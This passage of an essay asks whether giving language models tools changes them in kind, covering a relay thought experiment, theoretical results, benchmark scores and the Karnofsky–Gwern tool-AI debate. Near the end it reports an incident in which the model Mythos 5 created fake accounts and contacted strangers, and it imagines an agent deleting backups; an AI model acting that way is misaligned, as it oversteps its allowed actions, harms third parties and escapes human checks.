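Others see continuity. For them, tools are one improvement among several, alongside larger networks, longer contexts and better training.

### A person who types what the model writes

Suppose Nadia looks after a company's servers. She chats with a model that has no tools, runs every command it writes, and pastes the output back. The model can now read and delete files and react to error messages, as a coding agent can. It still acts only through a person, but that no longer limits it much.

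The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), makes a similar point about Google Maps, which only displays routes. So many drivers follow these routes that the drivers become "appendages" of the program, and together they can make traffic worse for everyone.

Nadia is much slower than a harness, though. Suppose the model takes four seconds to write a command, the computer takes one second to run it, and Nadia needs 15 seconds to copy text in both directions. A task with 500 commands then takes an agent about 42 minutes and Nadia almost three hours. Gwern applies Amdahl's law to such cases. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. Nadia's share is 0.75, so the work would go only a third faster even if the model and the computer took no time.

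Some tasks have too many steps for anyone to type. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. At three seconds a line, Nadia would need more than a year of nonstop typing to enter just the finished text.

Nadia can also refuse to run a command. If it would delete the backups, she may notice and stop, even if nobody planned for that case, whereas an agent stops only if the model or the harness stops it. But this protection depends on her reading the commands, and Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a system. If she pastes commands without reading them, she no longer makes any decisions, and the only remaining difference from an agent is speed.

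### What fixed weights cannot hold

Several researchers have tried to prove that tools add something no model could have on its own. The proofs hold, but their assumptions matter.

For facts, the clearest result is from Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Kim Perial, birthplace, United Kingdom). A model that has to recall every fact from its weights needs a number of weights P that grows at least in proportion to the number of facts:

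P ≥ c × number of facts

where c is a constant. A model with a database only has to copy the name and the attribute into a query and then copy the value into its answer. The number of weights this takes doesn't depend on how many people are in the database.

Experiments with small models showed the same pattern. Odonnat (2026), in a lecture of the same title, plotted the smallest model that could recall 95% of the facts. Without a database, the required size rose linearly with the number of facts. With one, it stopped rising after a certain point. Below that point, models trained to use the database tended to memorize the facts anyway. They learned to write queries that also worked on unfamiliar databases only when there were more facts to learn. The researchers also fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion weights. Memorizing many new facts made these models worse at HellaSwag, a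 test of everyday reasoning, but learning to query a database did not.

The proof assumes that the facts are unrelated, that recall must be perfect and that the right database exists. The experiments confirmed that related facts take fewer weights to store. Large models are also far from the limit. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. A model with a trillion weights could hold about 250 gigabytes, more than the whole text of the English Wikipedia. The sales manager in Lyon had a stronger reason to use a database than lack of space, because the client list had never been in the training data.

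For computations, Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer two theorems. The first concerns what a model is at all likely to write. For a problem x and a small threshold ε, they define a model's "empirical support" as

supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}

This is the set of outputs y that the model writes with a probability of at least ε. Now take a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle, an imaginary device that assigns every input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. A model that can call the oracle copies the string. The same model without it has to guess, so

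p_text(y) = p_tool(y) × 2^−m

For a 256-bit string, the last factor is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so the solution is in the model's support only when the model has the tool.

This proof relies mainly on the oracle, whose answers, by definition, nobody can work out. The theorem therefore applies better to a private database than to a calculator. Practical functions of this kind, such as SHA-256, follow a fixed procedure that a model could in principle carry out in a long chain of thought.

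Their second theorem covers that case by limiting the number of tokens. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while a model that checks them one by one in writing needs at least ten million. For any token budget, some problem is large enough that only the program fits. But Lin and Xu count strategies, and a different strategy may reach the same answer. A model asked to add up the whole numbers to ten million doesn't need a loop, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 directly. The theorem therefore rules out particular methods for a text-only model, and rules out the answer only if no shorter method exists.

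Lin and Xu also gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, a Python interpreter and trained it by reinforcement learning. They compared it with a text-only version on 512 very hard math problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. Even on the most abstract problems, where calculation is of little direct use, the model with Python led by about nine percentage points. Each response was limited to 16,384 tokens, though, and a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

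The most general result is that an external memory can let a language model run any algorithm. Without one, a model that always picks the most probable token and has a maximum context length can see only a finite number of different contexts. It is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, which can't check whether brackets match in texts of arbitrary length. Schuurmans removed this limit in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, to an external memory.

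The model acts as the processor. At each step, the harness fetches a prompt from memory, runs the model, looks for assignments in its output and stores the new values. The prompts imitate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program if it has enough time and an unlimited tape. This one has 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if the current cell contains 0, the machine leaves the 0, moves one cell to the right and switches to state B. The model has to write those three actions in a fixed notation. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 possible cases, and every output was correct.

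It took some effort, because the method failed with some other models and even this one couldn't reliably handle "if, then, else" instructions. The result is also weak evidence of skill, since the power comes from the unlimited memory and a table with 30 entries could replace the model.

A language model can be computationally universal without tools. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, thought the earlier result was weaker because outside programs had done part of the work. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without any tool and changed how it generates text. The model reads a short window at the start of a long text and adds its output to the end, then the window moves forward by one symbol. The text becomes a queue that holds intermediate results until the window reaches them. With a single prompt, Gemini correctly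 applied all 2,027 rules of a universal machine. This setup still needs something to store a text that can grow without limit, and ordinary chat programs don't work this way.

### The case for continuity

Someone who sees tool use as a change of degree can accept all these theorems and reply that they concern extreme cases. Nobody asks a model for every fact or for an unlimited computation, and in ordinary use, larger models, longer contexts and automatic retrieval can do much of what tools do.

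Recent research gives this view good support. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references. Recall rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how often the topic appears in the training data. Larger models improve mostly on obscure works, where a search engine would otherwise be most useful. Model size and topic frequency explained about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit the curve, so size is far from the only factor.

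An agent's weights can also change. *Route to Remember* (2026) compares two kinds of memory for an agent that works over many sessions. One trains the content of each session into the weights, and the other retrieves the five most relevant notes. For recent material, trained memory scored 59.9 and retrieval 47.8. Retrieval overtook trained memory for material about 20 sessions old, and at 80 sessions it scored 40.1 to trained memory's 32.4. The paper suggests using the weights for recent sessions and retrieval for older ones.

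*Externalise the Memory* (2026) found a much larger advantage for outside memory. Its agent has to reach targets in an environment, and the researchers had expected that training the agent's experience into its weights would make retrieval unnecessary. Instead, adding retrieval to a model with identical weights raised its success rate by 34 percentage points, nearly tripling it. The harness put the memories into the context before the model wrote anything, so the gain came from access to information and required no tool call. The result is therefore not strong evidence that tool use is a change in kind.

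Scores on knowledge tests also fit fairly well with the view that tool use is a change of degree. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions from many subjects. Notes on Anthropic's tests, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code. It therefore got 18% fewer questions wrong with tools. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning, because the version with tools could use up to three million tokens and summarized its context as it went.

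A better model helped about as much as the tools did. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is 9.5 points above Mythos Preview with tools, while tools had added 7.9 points. Differences of this size also depend on test conditions. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* repeats Anthropic's figure of 59.0% for Fable 5 without tools, while *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives 53% from an Artificial Analysis test in which the model refused 9% of the questions.

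The exam suits a model without tools, however, because an expert could know or work out every answer. Results are very different when the answer is in a file. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks with real PDF documents, Fable 5 completed 29.8% without tools, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Python can presumably extract tables and text that the model misreads on the page. For tasks that require an action, such as moving files to another folder, every model scores zero without tools. The change is therefore mostly one of degree for recall and reasoning, less so for work with documents, and one of kind for actions.

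### Feedback and skill

Lin and Xu give an example of a model using feedback to work on a hard math problem. The model worked out from a simple case that an unknown constant might be √3, then wrote short programs to test this value in other cases. Once the tests supported the value, the model switched to looking for a proof.

The obvious objection is that Auto-GPT had the same loop in 2023 and seldom finished long tasks. If the loop stayed the same and the results improved, better models must have made the difference. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it similarly observed that the model's lead over Anthropic's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex.

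But a skilled model may still need the loop. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, the result reveals the error with probability d, and the model then repairs it with probability r. The share of steps with an error that remains is

e × (1 − d × r)

If either d or r is zero, the loop achieves nothing. The following figures are invented, with d = 0.9 wherever there is feedback:

| Model | Errors per step (e) | Repairs (r) | Success over 50 steps |
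| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less skilled, no feedback | 5% | – | 8% |
| Less skilled, with feedback | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| More skilled, no feedback | 1% | – | 61% |
| More skilled, with feedback | 1% | 90% | 91% |

Skill makes the larger difference here, as the objection claims. Feedback hardly helps the less skilled model, but it removes three quarters of the better model's failures. The formula also leaves out tasks where a later step depends on something nobody could know in advance, such as the contents of an error message. Even a perfect model would need the result of the earlier step to complete those tasks.

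More feedback from tools doesn't always improve a model's results. Lin and Xu trained another version of their model to use Python earlier and more often. It made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed the same. Megagon, an AI research lab, describes a 2026 study in which tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points, but models without tools often gave better reasoning because models with tools relied on tool output in place of reasoning.

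The value of d also depends on what the tool can check. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) is about translating mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean. The Lean compiler can confirm that a statement is well formed, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. If a model leaves out the condition that a number must be positive, the result may still compile but be a different theorem. The paper therefore adds a separate check of whether the two versions agree.

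Tool results can also be wrong, so models need skill in judging when to rely on them. *MemToC* (2026) tests models on 542 factual questions in which a tool's answer may conflict with what the model learned in training, and either can be correct. Fine-tuning can make models better at choosing the correct answer, but it often makes them worse at declining to answer.

### The debate over tool AI

Years before language models could call tools, people argued about whether advanced AI would act or only advise. In that debate, "tool AI" meant an AI system that people use as a tool, not a program that a model calls.

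Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of an organization that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then explains that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. He thought tools would be much safer than agents, and argued that they should be "our default picture of how AGI will work" because nearly all software could run that way. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. A person who sees both plans can reject the first.

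Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. One was that even a tool has to act to collect data. He was willing to allow a fixed set of safe actions, such as Google queries, and to remove human checks one at a time once experience showed they were unnecessary. Another was that people would build agents anyway to gain an advantage over rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

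Gwern's essay argues that tool AI is unstable for two reasons. The economic reason is that customers want results more than advice, and a person who approves every step becomes the slowest part of the process. Gwern's example is chess played by people with computer help. At first, strong players chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

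The other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and what to try next. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can take no actions. Lin and Xu use the same step to show that a model with Python can do everything the text-only model can. Both arguments are about what is possible. In practice, a model has to learn when not to use its tools, a condition Gwern mentions. Luo and colleagues found that access to tools lowered their untrained model's scores on three of four tests.

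Karnofsky's picture fitted the first chat models surprisingly well. They had broad abilities and only gave advice, which someone who thought general intelligence required agency would not have expected. He was also right that calculating an action and carrying it out are separable. But this meant programmers could add the second step later, and a loop of about ten lines was enough to turn a chat model into an agent. His picture no longer describes the default, because the leading companies now train and sell agents.

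Gwern's economic prediction has held up best. Developers do use reinforcement learning to train models to act, and one benefit is better answers, although the gain of eight points on Humanity's Last Exam is modest. Gwern gave much less weight to plain text prediction, which turned out to produce most of the skills that agents need. Gwern later added to the essay that GPT-3 had shown how well a model trained only to predict text can imitate an agent.

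*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defends a later version of the tool picture, in which advanced AI consists of many services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Gwern summarizes Drexler as expecting specialized tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. So far, general models have mostly won instead, but companies often run them inside fixed workflows with limited permissions, which is closer to Drexler's services than to one agent in charge of everything.

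### Three meanings of "in kind"

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "in kind" means, and another thought experiment helps to separate the possible meanings. Two copies of a model have identical weights, but one is in a chat window and the other has a command line on a company's server. When asked to free up disk space, both write the same command, which deletes a folder of backups. The server runs the command and the backups are lost, while the chat window only displays it as text.

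Tool use is a change in kind if it makes new tasks possible, and it clearly does when the task is to take an action or to get information that nobody has put into the context. A model without tools could not delete a file even if it had a hundred times as many weights. For recall and arithmetic, the change is one of degree, because better models can do more and more of this work without a tool. LLaMA, for example, matched Toolformer's arithmetic without a calculator.

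If a change in kind means new risks, the answer depends on the tool. A calculator adds almost none, but a command line lets one wrong output do permanent damage before anyone has read it. A user could do the same damage by pasting in the model's command, so the harm isn't new, but it no longer requires a person's mistake or consent. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 created fake accounts and contacted strangers without anyone relaying its messages, whereas a person typing everything for it would have had many chances to refuse.

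A change in kind could also mean a new sort of system, but the case for this reading is the weakest. The two copies are the same network, and any test that looks only at their text will give the same result for both until the first command returns its output. The arrangement around them differs, and it varies by degree. A model may be allowed only to search, to save drafts, to pay bills up to €50, or to run any command with a person's approval. Nadia's chat window is also on this scale, and its place depends on how carefully she reads. Anyone judging whether a system is safe therefore needs to know not only the weights but also which calls the harness will run and who can stop them.
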